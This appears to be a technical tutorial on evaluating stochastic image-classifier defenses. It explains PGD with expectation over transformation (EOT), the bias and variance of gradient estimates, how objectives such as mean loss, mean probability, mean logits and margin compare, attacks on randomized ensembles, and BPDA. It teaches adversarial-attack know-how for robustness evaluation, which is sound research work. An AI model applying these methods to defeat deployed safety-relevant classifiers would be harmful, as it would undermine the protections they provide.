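# Estimating gradients to attack classifiers with random outputs

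## Why a random defense gives the attacker a noisy gradient

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the standard case, the model is a neural network that classifies images, and the alteration, called a perturbation, is one that a person would hardly notice. Researchers test a defense by attacking it themselves and reporting robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. High robust accuracy may mean only that the attack was weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defenses from one machine-learning conference and broke six completely and a seventh partly, within the limits that the defenders had set.

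Some defenses use a stochastic classifier, which makes new random choices each time it runs and so can give different outputs for the same image. Most attacks follow a gradient, but the gradient of a stochastic classifier also changes from run to run, so the attacker has to estimate a useful direction from noisy gradient samples.

### Projected gradient descent

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and how the defense works. For a stochastic classifier, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the values drawn at test time.

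The attacker may change the image only within a fixed limit. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color images in ten classes, a common limit is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most eight steps, and can change all of them by that much at once.

Within that limit the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the classifier's loss $L$ (usually cross-entropy) as large as possible. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for this kind of limit as

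$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $f(x)$ is the vector of logits (the class scores that the network outputs before softmax turns them into probabilities), $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the result onto the allowed set. Despite its name, the attack increases the loss. Taking the sign keeps the direction of each partial derivative and discards its size. If no pixel value may move by more than $\alpha$ in one step, this is the best use of the gradient, because to first order the loss rises most when every value moves the full $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it.

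Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they treated PGD as a stand-in for all attacks that use only gradients. But their networks were deterministic, so one backward pass gave the exact gradient.

### Where the randomness enters, and how it becomes a label

Some stochastic classifiers transform the input at random, for instance by rescaling the image to a random size and padding it with zeros. Others randomize the network's weights or activations, as in stochastic activation pruning, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero in every layer. Purification defenses pass the image through a generative model before an ordinary classifier sees it. A diffusion model adds noise and then removes it over many steps, while an energy-based model makes the image more likely under the model through many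 noisy gradient steps. Purification can add a lot of randomness. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows three visibly different outputs of a diffusion model for one input image, and reports that this variation alone can make the classifier mislabel images it otherwise gets right.

A draw, written $\theta$, is one realization of all the random choices in a single run, and the logits for an image $x$ are $f(x;\theta)$. A defense also needs a decision rule that turns one or more draws into a label. The simplest rule takes a single draw and returns its top class. A majority vote runs several draws and returns the most frequent label. Other rules average over the draws before choosing a label. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) averages the probabilities, and *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) averages the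 logits. With enough draws, the averaged logits approach their expectation, which is a deterministic function of the image.

Measured robust accuracy depends considerably on the prediction rule and the number of draws it uses. For their energy-based defense, Hill and colleagues found many images whose predicted label still varied with about 10 draws but was consistently correct with about 150. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) ran three trials of an attack on diffusion purification with the same 60 images. Robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% under a single-draw rule and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50 draws per prediction.

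The definition of a successful attack matters even more. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attacked a diffusion purifier and checked ten draws per image. Robust accuracy was 17.19% when one wrong label among the ten counted as a success, and 39.45% when the majority vote had to be wrong.

### The gradient of an expected loss

Since the attacker does not know which draw will come up, a natural goal is a perturbation $\delta$ that does well on average:

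$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\delta), \qquad J(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(f(x+\delta;\theta), y)\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the limit, such as 8/255. Nobody can compute this expectation exactly for a realistic defense. But the gradient can move inside it:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(f(x+\delta;\theta), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta;\theta), y)\big].$$

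The right-hand side is an average of ordinary gradients, and the attacker can sample it. Take $n$ draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$, differentiate the loss for each, and average:

$$\hat g_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta;\theta_i), y).$$

Averaging gradients over random draws is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and EOT-20 uses 20 draws at every attack step. PGD then uses the sign of $\hat g_n$ in place of the sign of the exact gradient. The attack algorithm in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) does this, averaging over draws and then taking a signed and projected step. Exchanging gradient and expectation can fail when the loss jumps as the input changes or when the input affects which draws are likely. Kassis and colleagues, for example, invoke smoothness before they make this exchange for diffusion purification.

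Before EOT was used to attack defenses, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make adversarial objects that fool a classifier in the physical world, where earlier adversarial images tended to stop working once the camera moved. They treated viewpoint, lighting and camera noise as a random transformation, maximized the expected log-probability of a chosen wrong class, and sampled new transformations at each gradient step. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs altered this way, the classifier returned the chosen wrong class under 96.4% of random transformations on average. It also classified their 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

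The randomness in that work came from the physical world. A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied the same average to randomness added by a defender. They used the term "stochastic gradients" for the problem that a single sample of the randomness gives a wrong estimate of the true gradient. Against stochastic activation pruning, they combined ten draws per step and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). The paper that introduced random resizing and padding had reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and had called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. EOT reduced that defense's accuracy to 0% too, even when an attack counted as a success only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

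In 2022, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reported reruns of both 2018 attacks with a single draw per step instead of an average over several, and both still succeeded on every image. Noise in the gradient had therefore done little to protect those two defenses. It matters more for defenses with more randomness, but we need a way to measure the gradient's error to say how much.

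### Bias and variance

Let $G$ be the gradient of the objective that the attacker means to optimize, let $g$ be the gradient that the attacker computes from one draw, and let $\mu = \mathbb{E}[g]$ be its average over all draws. The bias is the gap $b = \mu - G$. The variance is the spread around the estimate's own average, $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\|g-\mu\|^2$. For the mean of $n$ independent draws,

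$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g_n - G\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

This follows from expanding the expected square of $\hat g_n - G = (\hat g_n - \mu) + b$. The cross term vanishes because $\hat g_n - \mu$ averages to zero. The noise term is the expected squared length of a sum of $n$ independent errors, divided by $n^2$, which equals $n\sigma^2/n^2 = \sigma^2/n$.

Averaging 20 draws instead of 1 shrinks the typical length of the noise by a factor of about 4.5, and halving it again takes 80 draws. Averaging does not reduce bias, so an attacker who averages a wrong derivative over a thousand draws gets a precise estimate of the wrong vector. Some attacks accept this bias to save memory or to get past a step that has no useful derivative. They most often use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense forward but differentiates a smooth stand-in. Du and colleagues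 tested exact derivatives and BPDA against two diffusion purifiers, averaging 20 draws per step in both cases, and robust accuracy was more than 40 points higher under BPDA.

The formula assumes that draws are independent and that the attacker averages per-draw gradients. If the attacker instead averages the outputs before computing the loss, the gradient estimate can have a bias that shrinks as $n$ grows.

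*DRIFT* (2025) tests the variance term fairly directly. Its PGD attack on a stochastic defense used 5, 10 and 20 draws per step, with all other settings fixed. Robust accuracy fell with each doubling, by about 19 points in total at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 6.34 of those points came from the last doubling. Less noise clearly helped, but the 20-draw attack also used four times as much computation as the 5-draw attack, and the test doesn't show whether using that computation for more steps would have helped as much.

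### Direction and sign

Cosine similarity is a more relevant measure than squared error for a PGD attacker, because doubling $\hat g_n$ changes its squared error but not the signed step. Cosine similarity, $\hat g_n \cdot G / (\|\hat g_n\|\,\|G\|)$, compares only the directions of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For an unbiased estimate in many dimensions, it is roughly $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/(n\|G\|^2)}$. If the noise in one draw is ten times as long as the true gradient, the cosine similarity is about 0.10 with one draw, 0.41 with 20 draws, and 0.71 with 100.

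Sign agreement is closer still to what the attack uses. It is the share of coordinates on which two gradients have the same sign. If $s_j$ is the sign that the attacker uses for coordinate $j$, then a step of size $\alpha$ changes the objective, to first order and before projection, by

$$\alpha \sum_j s_j G_j = \alpha\Big(\sum_{\text{right sign}} |G_j| - \sum_{\text{wrong sign}} |G_j|\Big).$$

Choosing the signs at random makes no progress on average. A wrong sign reduces progress a lot where the true derivative is large and almost not at all where it is near zero, so the number of matching signs is only a rough measure of progress.

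Sitawarin and colleagues measured variance, cosine similarity and sign agreement, and found them highly correlated. They took the sign of each single-draw gradient and compared these signed gradients with their mean, because they couldn't compute the true gradient. The variance per coordinate of the signed gradients can hardly exceed 1, the value for coin flips. Their baseline EOT attack on a defense with many random image transformations had a variance of 0.97. If every coordinate behaved alike, a single draw would agree with the more common sign about 59% of the time, not much better than chance. The attack was correspondingly weak and left 70.79% robust accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

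Averaging gradients over many draws strengthens a weak signal, but slowly. If a coordinate's mean derivative is a tenth of its standard deviation across draws, and the noise is normally distributed, a single draw has the correct sign 54% of the time. The average of 20 draws has the correct sign 67% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 84%.

When the noise is skewed, an unbiased gradient estimate can still produce a biased step. If a derivative is −1 with probability 0.9 and +11 with probability 0.1, its mean is +0.2, so the pixel value should go up. But an attacker who takes one draw per step and keeps only the sign will push it down nine times out of ten. Averaging ten draws before taking the sign gives the right direction about 65% of the time. Ten small signed steps can therefore produce a different input than one step from ten averaged draws, although both use ten draws.

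### What the attacker has to choose

An attack's compute can be measured in gradient computations, each of which is one forward and one backward pass for one input and one random draw. An attack with $k$ steps and $m$ draws per step needs $k \times m$ of them. *TARO* (2026) tests a diffusion purifier at a perturbation limit of 8/255 with an attack of 20 steps and 20 draws per step, or 400 gradient computations per image. Du and colleagues use 100 steps with 20 draws each on CIFAR-10, or 2,000 per image. They report that such attacks can take several days, since each pass runs through an entire purification process.

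An attacker with limited computation must decide whether to average losses, probabilities or logits across draws, and whether to differentiate each draw exactly or through an approximation. If the defense has jumps, or randomness that depends on the input, the plain EOT average must be corrected or replaced. The attacker must also divide the computation between draws and steps. Momentum can carry over information from earlier steps, and the attacker may reuse old draws instead of sampling new ones. An evaluator can also give the attacker the draw that the defense will use at test time (a known-draw attack), which makes the gradient exact for that draw but changes what the attack tests. In every case, both the gradient estimate and the finished adversarial examples need to be checked on draws that weren't used to make them.

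## What to average: losses, probabilities or logits

EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the gradients of those losses. An attacker can also average the classifier's outputs first and compute one loss from the average. The outputs may be probabilities or logits, and the loss may be cross-entropy or the difference between two logits. These choices define different objectives, whose gradients point in different directions even when unlimited draws remove all noise from the estimates.

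### Four objectives and their gradients

Let $z_{i,c}$ be the logit of class $c$ in draw $i$, $p_{i,c}$ the matching softmax probability, and $p_i = p_{i,y}$ the probability of the true class $y$. The cross-entropy of one draw is $\ell_i = -\log p_i$. All gradients below are with respect to the perturbation $\delta$.

The mean loss, $J_{\text{loss}} = \frac1n\sum_i \ell_i$, is the EOT objective from the previous section. Its gradient gives every draw's $\nabla\ell_i$ the same weight, $1/n$.

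An attacker who averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm gets

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i p_i\Big), \qquad \nabla J_{\text{prob}} = -\frac{\sum_i \nabla p_i}{\sum_j p_j} = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla \ell_i .$$

The last step uses $\nabla p_i = -p_i\nabla\ell_i$. The loss gradients are the same as before, but draw $i$ now has weight $p_i/\sum_j p_j$. A draw that already misclassifies the input has a small $p_i$ and contributes little to the sum, so the attack works mostly on draws that still classify it correctly.

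For the mean logits, let $\bar z_c = \frac1n\sum_i z_{i,c}$ and let $q$ be the softmax of $\bar z$. Then

$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log q_y, \qquad \nabla J_{\text{logit}} = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_c \big(q_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\big)\nabla z_{i,c}.$$

The gradient of the mean loss has the same form, with each draw's own $p_{i,c}$ in place of the shared $q_c$. Each draw's weight in this gradient therefore depends on its confidence, whereas averaging the logits gives all draws the same weight.

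The margin also uses mean logits but drops the softmax. It is the best wrong logit minus the true one:

$$J_{\text{margin}} = \max_{c\ne y}\bar z_c - \bar z_y, \qquad \nabla J_{\text{margin}} = \frac1n\sum_i\big(\nabla z_{i,k} - \nabla z_{i,y}\big),$$

where $k$ is the wrong class with the highest mean logit. With two classes, this gradient points in exactly the same direction as the gradient of cross-entropy on the mean logits, so PGD takes the same signed step for both. With more classes, cross-entropy also raises the other wrong classes in proportion to $q_c$, while the margin ignores all of them except $k$.

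### An example with three draws

Suppose there are two classes and three draws, with true-class probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Two draws are right, and the third is confidently wrong. To compare the objectives on one scale, express each gradient through the draw's log-odds $u_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, which is the true logit minus the wrong one. The log-odds here are 2.20, 2.20 and −4.60. Since $\nabla\ell_i = -(1-p_i)\nabla u_i$, each objective pushes the log-odds down with the following weights:

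| Objective | Draw with 0.9 | Draw with 0.9 | Draw with 0.01 | Share of weight on draws still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.33 | 17% |
| Mean probability | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 95% |
| Mean logits, cross-entropy | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 67% |
| Mean logits, margin | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 67% |

The mean loss puts 83% of its weight on a draw that is already wrong. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the attack can keep raising the loss on that draw without changing any label. Lowering the third probability from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the mean loss from 1.61 to 4.68, but lowers the mean probability only from 0.603 to 0.600.

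By Jensen's inequality, the mean loss is never smaller than the loss of the mean probability. *CAAD 2018* (2018) used this to justify the mean loss in a targeted attack on several networks, where the attacker minimizes the loss for a chosen wrong class. Lowering the mean loss lowers an upper bound on the loss of the mean probability. This argument doesn't apply to an untargeted attack, which maximizes the loss, because raising the upper bound need not raise the loss of the mean probability.

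Attacking only the largest loss among the draws would take this flaw to its extreme by putting all the weight on the third draw. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) tried this against four networks trained on adversarial examples, and maximizing the largest of the four losses was a significantly weaker attack than maximizing their mean. An attack in the report on the *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) instead switched each network's loss on or off at every step, depending on its size, to focus computation on the networks that needed it. Averaging probabilities does something similar, but gradually.

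The mean probability also has the weakness that its gradient gives little weight to confident draws. The weight on a draw's log-odds is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest at $p_i = 0.5$ and small near 0 and 1. A draw with probability 0.999 gets about one ninetieth of the weight of a draw with probability 0.9. Early in an attack, when most draws are confidently right, a few uncertain draws therefore supply most of the gradient. Averaging logits avoids this problem because a draw's weight doesn't depend on its confidence, but draws that are already wrong then keep their full weight too.

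### Which estimates are biased

An attacker estimates the true expectation by averaging $n$ draws. For the mean loss, this gives an unbiased gradient, as the previous section showed. Computing cross-entropy on averaged outputs gives a biased gradient, because the logarithm of a sample mean does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the true mean.

With $n$ draws per step, the mean-probability gradient is on average the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[-\log \bar p_n]$, where $\bar p_n$ is the mean of $n$ sampled probabilities. For $n=1$ this is the expected loss that ordinary EOT maximizes, so an attacker who uses one draw per step isn't attacking the mean probability. As $n$ grows, the objective approaches $-\log \mathbb{E}[p]$, with a gap that shrinks roughly as $1/n$. Adding draws therefore reduces the noise and also gradually changes the objective.

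This bias is less harmful when the attack takes signed steps. The estimate is $-\sum_i\nabla p_i$ divided by the positive number $\sum_j p_j$. The division doesn't change any sign, so the signed step is the same as if the attack used the numerator alone. The numerator is an unbiased estimate, up to a constant factor, of the gradient of $-\mathbb{E}[p]$, which has the same direction as the gradient of $-\log\mathbb{E}[p]$. The estimate is still noisy, and taking the sign of a noisy average still distorts the step. The scale of the estimate matters again if the attack adds up raw gradients from several steps.

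This helps to explain a result from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They noted that their mean-probability gradient was biased, but it still gave their strongest attacks. They also tried an unbiased estimator that needs no backward pass: multiply each draw's output probability by the Gaussian noise that the defense added in that draw, then average the products. That attack was quite weak, and they suspected that the estimator's variance was too high.

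Cross-entropy on the mean logits is biased too, because the weights $q_c$ come from the same noisy average as the logits they multiply. With two classes the bias again affects only the length of the gradient, but with more it can also change the direction, because noise changes the relative weights of the wrong classes.

Sitawarin and colleagues describe the gradient estimate for the margin loss as unbiased because the loss is linear in the logits. That is true only while the wrong class with the highest logit stays the same from sample to sample. Suppose the expected logits of two wrong classes are 0.1 apart, and the difference between their logits is normally distributed across draws with a standard deviation of 1. An average of 10 draws gives the higher logit to the class with the lower expected logit about 38% of the time, and an average of 100 draws does so about 16% of the time. In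 those steps, the attack pushes toward that class instead of the better one. The maximum of noisy averages also tends to be too high, so the sampled margin makes the attack look closer to success than it is.

The attacker can remove this bias by choosing a target class and keeping it. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a targeted version of the margin gave a slightly weaker attack than the untargeted one. After 800 steps, robust accuracy was 59.7% with the targeted margin and 58.3% with the untargeted one. In their setting, switching between classes seems to have weakened the attack less than keeping one target did.

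The objectives also differ in memory use. For the mean loss, the attacker can process one draw at a time and add up the gradients. The same works for mean probability with signed steps, using the gradients of $p_i$ instead of $\ell_i$. For cross-entropy on the mean logits, the attacker must average the logits over all draws before starting any backward pass. This means either holding all the draws in memory or running them forward once, saving the random seeds, and running them again for the backward pass. For the margin, the attacker only needs to know beforehand which wrong class is ahead. An extra forward pass per draw adds considerable computation for a diffusion purifier, where a single run already takes a lot.

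### Matching the decision rule, or not

In the three-draw example, the result depends on the decision rule. A majority vote is correct by two to one, and the mean probability of 0.603 also gives the correct class. The mean log-odds are −0.067, so a defense that averages logits is wrong. A defense that uses a single draw is correct two times in three. An attacker who tracked only the mean logits would stop here and report success, although the image would reliably fool only one of the four defenses.

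The choice of what to average also matters to defenders. Sitawarin and colleagues chose to average probabilities in their own defense after finding that averaging logits gave poor robustness and majority voting gave poor accuracy on unaltered images. One very confident wrong draw can outweigh several moderately confident correct ones in a mean of logits, but in a mean of $n$ probabilities no draw can change the result by more than $1/n$.

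The obvious choice for an attacker is to average whatever the defense averages, whether probabilities or logits. If the defense uses a single draw or a majority vote, the attacker wants to reduce the share of draws that the defense gets right. The attacker can't follow the gradient of that share directly, because most tiny changes to the image don't change a draw's label. Mean probability is a reasonable substitute, since each draw contributes a number between 0 and 1, as it would if the attacker scored it as right or wrong.

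But the objective that best matches the defense may be hard to optimize. When most draws are confidently right, small changes to the image barely affect the mean probability but still affect the mean logits. An attacker can legitimately follow the mean logits and then test the finished image under the defense's real rule, as long as the attack doesn't stop when the mean logits change sign. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* also used an attack objective that didn't match the defense's rule. It tested defenses by majority vote, usually over 500 draws, but took its attack gradients from the single-draw classifier.

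The right objective depends on the definition of success. If an attack succeeds when any of ten draws gives a wrong label, an image that the defense classifies correctly 90% of the time gets ten correct labels only 35% of the time. The attacker therefore needs to fool only a small share of the draws. Sitawarin and colleagues remark that the best attack under such a criterion would differ greatly from EOT, because the expectation matters much less.

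### What the experiments found

One early test on a stochastic classifier targeted randomized smoothing, a defense that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. The defense comes with a mathematical guarantee for small perturbations. In 2019 Salman and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier through its mean probability and argued that the mean loss was the wrong objective. They argued that an attacker using the mean loss searches for an image that fools the underlying network both with and without noise, but should instead lower the average prediction that determines the smoothed label. They report that earlier researchers had tried the mean loss and found it ineffective.

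Sitawarin and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in 2022. Their defense applied 14 random image transformations, such as blurring, flipping and JPEG compression, and averaged the probabilities from 20 draws. They attacked 1,000 images from Imagenette with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 10 draws per step. Without an attack, the defense classified 89.0% of the images correctly. They tested each finished image ten times with new random choices and averaged the results, which gave these robust accuracies:

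| Objective | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Mean probability | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Margin on mean logits | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |

The choice makes little difference after 50 steps, but the gaps grow with more steps, so a short evaluation could miss them. Between 200 and 800 steps, the mean-loss attack gains less than 2 points, while mean probability gains 6 and the margin almost 8. Cross-entropy on the mean logits was also among the strongest attacks, which suggests that much of the advantage came from averaging logits rather than from the particular form of the margin.

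However, the mean-loss row isn't a fair comparison, because only that attack reshuffled the order of the transformations for every draw. The others kept one order for all the draws in a step. In a separate test, just fixing the order lowered the robust accuracy under the mean loss by about 19 points, more than the gap between the top and bottom rows. The table therefore can't show whether the mean loss is weaker, or by how much.

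The comparison between mean probability and the margin doesn't have this problem. Both attacks used a fixed order, and the margin was ahead by 5 points after 200 steps and by 7 after 800. The paper's confidence intervals, about half a point either way, cover only the defense's randomness at test time. The paper also reports the 200-step results twice for the same settings, which gives a better measure of the noise. The two sets differ by up to 1.1 points, so a gap of 5 to 7 is probably real. The margin attack therefore did better even though it deliberately didn't match the defense's decision rule, which averaged probabilities.

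### Stronger attacks and lower variance

Sitawarin and colleagues explain these results by the variance of the gradient estimates. Across their attacks, lower variance went with lower robust accuracy. Mean loss had the highest variance of the three objectives in the table, and the margin had the lowest. In one variant of the margin attack, they also halved the part of the gradient that flows through the network's residual blocks, relative to the part that skips them. Although this deliberately biases the gradient, it reduced the variance further and left only 51.7% robust accuracy after 800 steps.

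The correlation comes from a few attacks on one defense, and part of it can't be due to the choice of objective. The researchers measured variance on signed single-draw gradients. With one draw, mean loss and mean probability have the same signed gradient, so a difference in variance between them must have another source, most likely the shuffled order. The margin's gradient differs from theirs even with one draw. Cross-entropy mixes the wrong classes in proportions that change from draw to draw, while the margin uses just two logits with fixed coefficients, which may be why its gradient is more stable.

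Averaging over several draws should give the mean logits a further advantage that a single-draw measurement can't detect. Suppose the draws' log-odds gradients are independent and equally noisy, and treat the weights $w_i$ as fixed. The weighted average is then as noisy as a plain average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

draws. In the three-draw example this is 1.4 for mean loss, 2.2 for mean probability and 3 for both mean-logit objectives. Unequal weights waste draws. For mean probability the waste may be worth it, since the draws it neglects are often ones the attacker has already won. For mean loss it is harder to justify.

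### Evidence from attacks on several networks

Attacks on groups of fixed networks raise the same question, since a group of networks is like a stochastic classifier with a few possible draws. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared the mean loss, mean probability and mean logits on four ImageNet networks. They attacked three networks at a time and tested the resulting images on the fourth, which is like a draw the attacker hasn't seen. They used 1,000 images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 10 signed steps.

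Without momentum, attacks that averaged logits fooled the held-out network in 43.5% to 72.1% of cases, depending on the network. That was 2.5 to 9.4 points more than averaging probabilities, and 3.4 to 10.8 points more than averaging losses. Averaging logits also did best in nearly every test on the three attacked networks. Averaging probabilities was slightly ahead in one of the four groupings, by 99.9% to 99.6%, although the paper calls the advantage of logits consistent. Transformation order does not confound this comparison, so it is better evidence against averaging losses than the table above. But the attacks were short and the networks had no special defense.

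Part of the margin's strength may be unrelated to averaging. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) compared cross-entropy with the margin on an ordinary deterministic network, in an attack that uses only the network's outputs. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin and 85.0% with cross-entropy. The paper attributes the gap to the margin always following the strongest wrong class. When the cross-entropy attack also committed to a promising wrong class, its success rate rose to 98.0%. The experiment used no gradients through the network, so it's only indirect evidence about PGD.

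### When no average is a good target

Unlike in the cases so far, a better average can fail to give a better attack on a randomized ensemble. This defense keeps a few trained networks and picks one at random for each image. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proposed a pair in which the second network learns from adversarial examples made against the first. An attack that works on one of them should then usually fail on the other. With only two possible draws, the attacker can compute the expected loss and its gradient exactly, without sampling. Under an attack that used this exact gradient, the pair kept 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

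Dbouk and Shanbhag's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) showed that most of this gain came from the attacker's objective. They proved that PGD on the expected loss can miss a successful perturbation even for linear classifiers. The gradient is a weighted sum of the members' attack directions, so PGD in effect attacks an average classifier that may not resemble any member.

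For example, suppose two linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, each 0.8 from the image, and the attacker can move the image a distance of 1. Moving straight toward either boundary crosses it and fools the defense half the time. Moving diagonally covers only 0.71 toward each boundary and fools neither classifier. But if each logit difference equals the distance to the boundary, the diagonal move gives a higher mean cross-entropy (0.65 against 0.58), a lower mean probability for the true class (0.52 against 0.57) and a lower mean log-odds. An attacker using any of the four objectives would therefore choose the diagonal move.

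If the classifiers are more confident, with all the logits 20 times as large, mean loss and mean probability both favor crossing one boundary. The mean logits still favor the diagonal, since multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change which move is better. Averaging logits gives every draw equal weight, which makes the mean easy to optimize but is a handicap when the draws need incompatible perturbations.

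Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, works on the ensemble's members one at a time. It approximates each network as linear around the current image, finds the nearest decision boundary and computes a perturbation large enough to cross it. It keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't go up. With perturbations limited to 8/255, an ensemble of two small ResNets on CIFAR-10 had 61.1% robust accuracy under PGD on the expected loss and 40.7% under ARC. The first network alone had 45.7% under PGD and 42.4% under ARC. Since ARC is only slightly stronger on a single network, most of the 20-point difference comes from how the two attacks treat the pair.

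Random restarts give the clearest sign that the objective was the problem. Restarting PGD ten times and keeping the perturbation with the highest expected loss produced a loss at least as high as a single random start did, but no more misclassifications. Robust accuracy was 63.0% with ten restarts and 62.8% with a single start.

Switching to mean logits made little or no difference. *Randomization matters* called averaging logits more efficient, but Dbouk and Shanbhag say its researchers preferred averaging losses because different networks can have logits on very different scales. Either choice is reasonable in principle, but neither solves the problem of incompatible directions.

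How much expected-loss PGD overestimates robustness depends on how different the ensemble's members are. For three networks trained to have different weaknesses, robust accuracy was 43.4% under expected-loss PGD but 14.9% under ARC. The gap was relatively small for networks that were trained independently with ordinary adversarial training. In 2023, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* introduced ARC-R, an attack that outperformed both ARC and the EOT-based attacks on CIFAR-10.

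An efficient general solution is unlikely. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) warned that attacking an average of classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective, and *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) showed that finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers. ARC goes through the classifiers one by one, so it can't be used when the randomness is continuous.

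It isn't clear how much of this applies to purification. All draws there pass through the same networks, which should make their weaknesses more alike. But *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the EOT average matched the gradient under a particular draw only marginally better than another draw's gradient did. An attacker can test whether draws conflict by making a perturbation for one draw and trying it on others. If it nearly always fails on the others, and averaged attacks also make little progress, a better average may not help.

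### What "EOT" means in practice

Papers and software use the same name for different objectives. The EOTPGD attack in torchattacks, a PyTorch attack library, adds up the cross-entropy gradients of separate draws, so its objective is the mean loss. By default, it takes 10 steps with 2 draws each, or 20 gradient computations per image. The attacks on purification described earlier use hundreds or thousands.

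Du and colleagues instead define EOT for diffusion and energy-based purification using the expected logits, and they judge the defense by its expected output over many draws. Their objective matches their decision rule, but they don't compare it with other objectives. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), EOT means averaging a defense's outputs over repeated queries, without computing a gradient through the network. A label such as "PGD with EOT-20" thus specifies the number of draws but not the objective, and two attacks with that label can yield robust accuracies several points apart.

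AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, has a "random" mode for stochastic classifiers. It runs two versions of PGD with 20 draws per step, one with cross-entropy and one with a rescaled logit margin. Against the defense of Sitawarin and colleagues, it left 88.6% robust accuracy, compared with 89.0% without any attack, so including the margin loss did not make it effective. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this weakness partly to early stopping. AutoAttack's attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which for a stochastic classifier may only be the result of an unlucky draw.

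## Differentiating through a single draw: exact and approximate backward passes

Whatever the attacker averages, each draw needs its own derivative. Many defenses transform the image at random and then classify the result, so their output is $f(t(x;\theta))$, where $t$ is the transformation or purification process and $f$ now stands for the classifier behind it. By the chain rule, the loss gradient for one draw is

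$$g_\theta = J_\theta^\top v_\theta .$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the transformed image, which ordinary backpropagation through the classifier computes. $J_\theta$ is the Jacobian of the transformation, the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. $J_\theta$ is the difficult part, because some transformations have no useful derivative, and differentiating through a purification process may take more memory than the attacker has.

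### BPDA step by step

Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA in 2018 for defenses of this kind. It keeps $v_\theta$ and replaces $J_\theta$ with the Jacobian $\tilde J_\theta$ of a smooth stand-in. For one draw, the attacker does the following:

1. Sample $\theta$ and run the real transformation to get $u = t(x;\theta)$.
2. Run the classifier on $u$ and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to $u$, which gives $v_\theta$ exactly.
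4. Multiply $v_\theta$ by $\tilde J_\theta^\top$ and use the result as the gradient for $x$.

To combine BPDA with EOT, the attacker repeats these steps for $n$ draws and averages the results. The attacker must use the real transformation in the forward pass, or else $v_\theta$ is computed at an image that the classifier never receives. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defense and failed completely against another.

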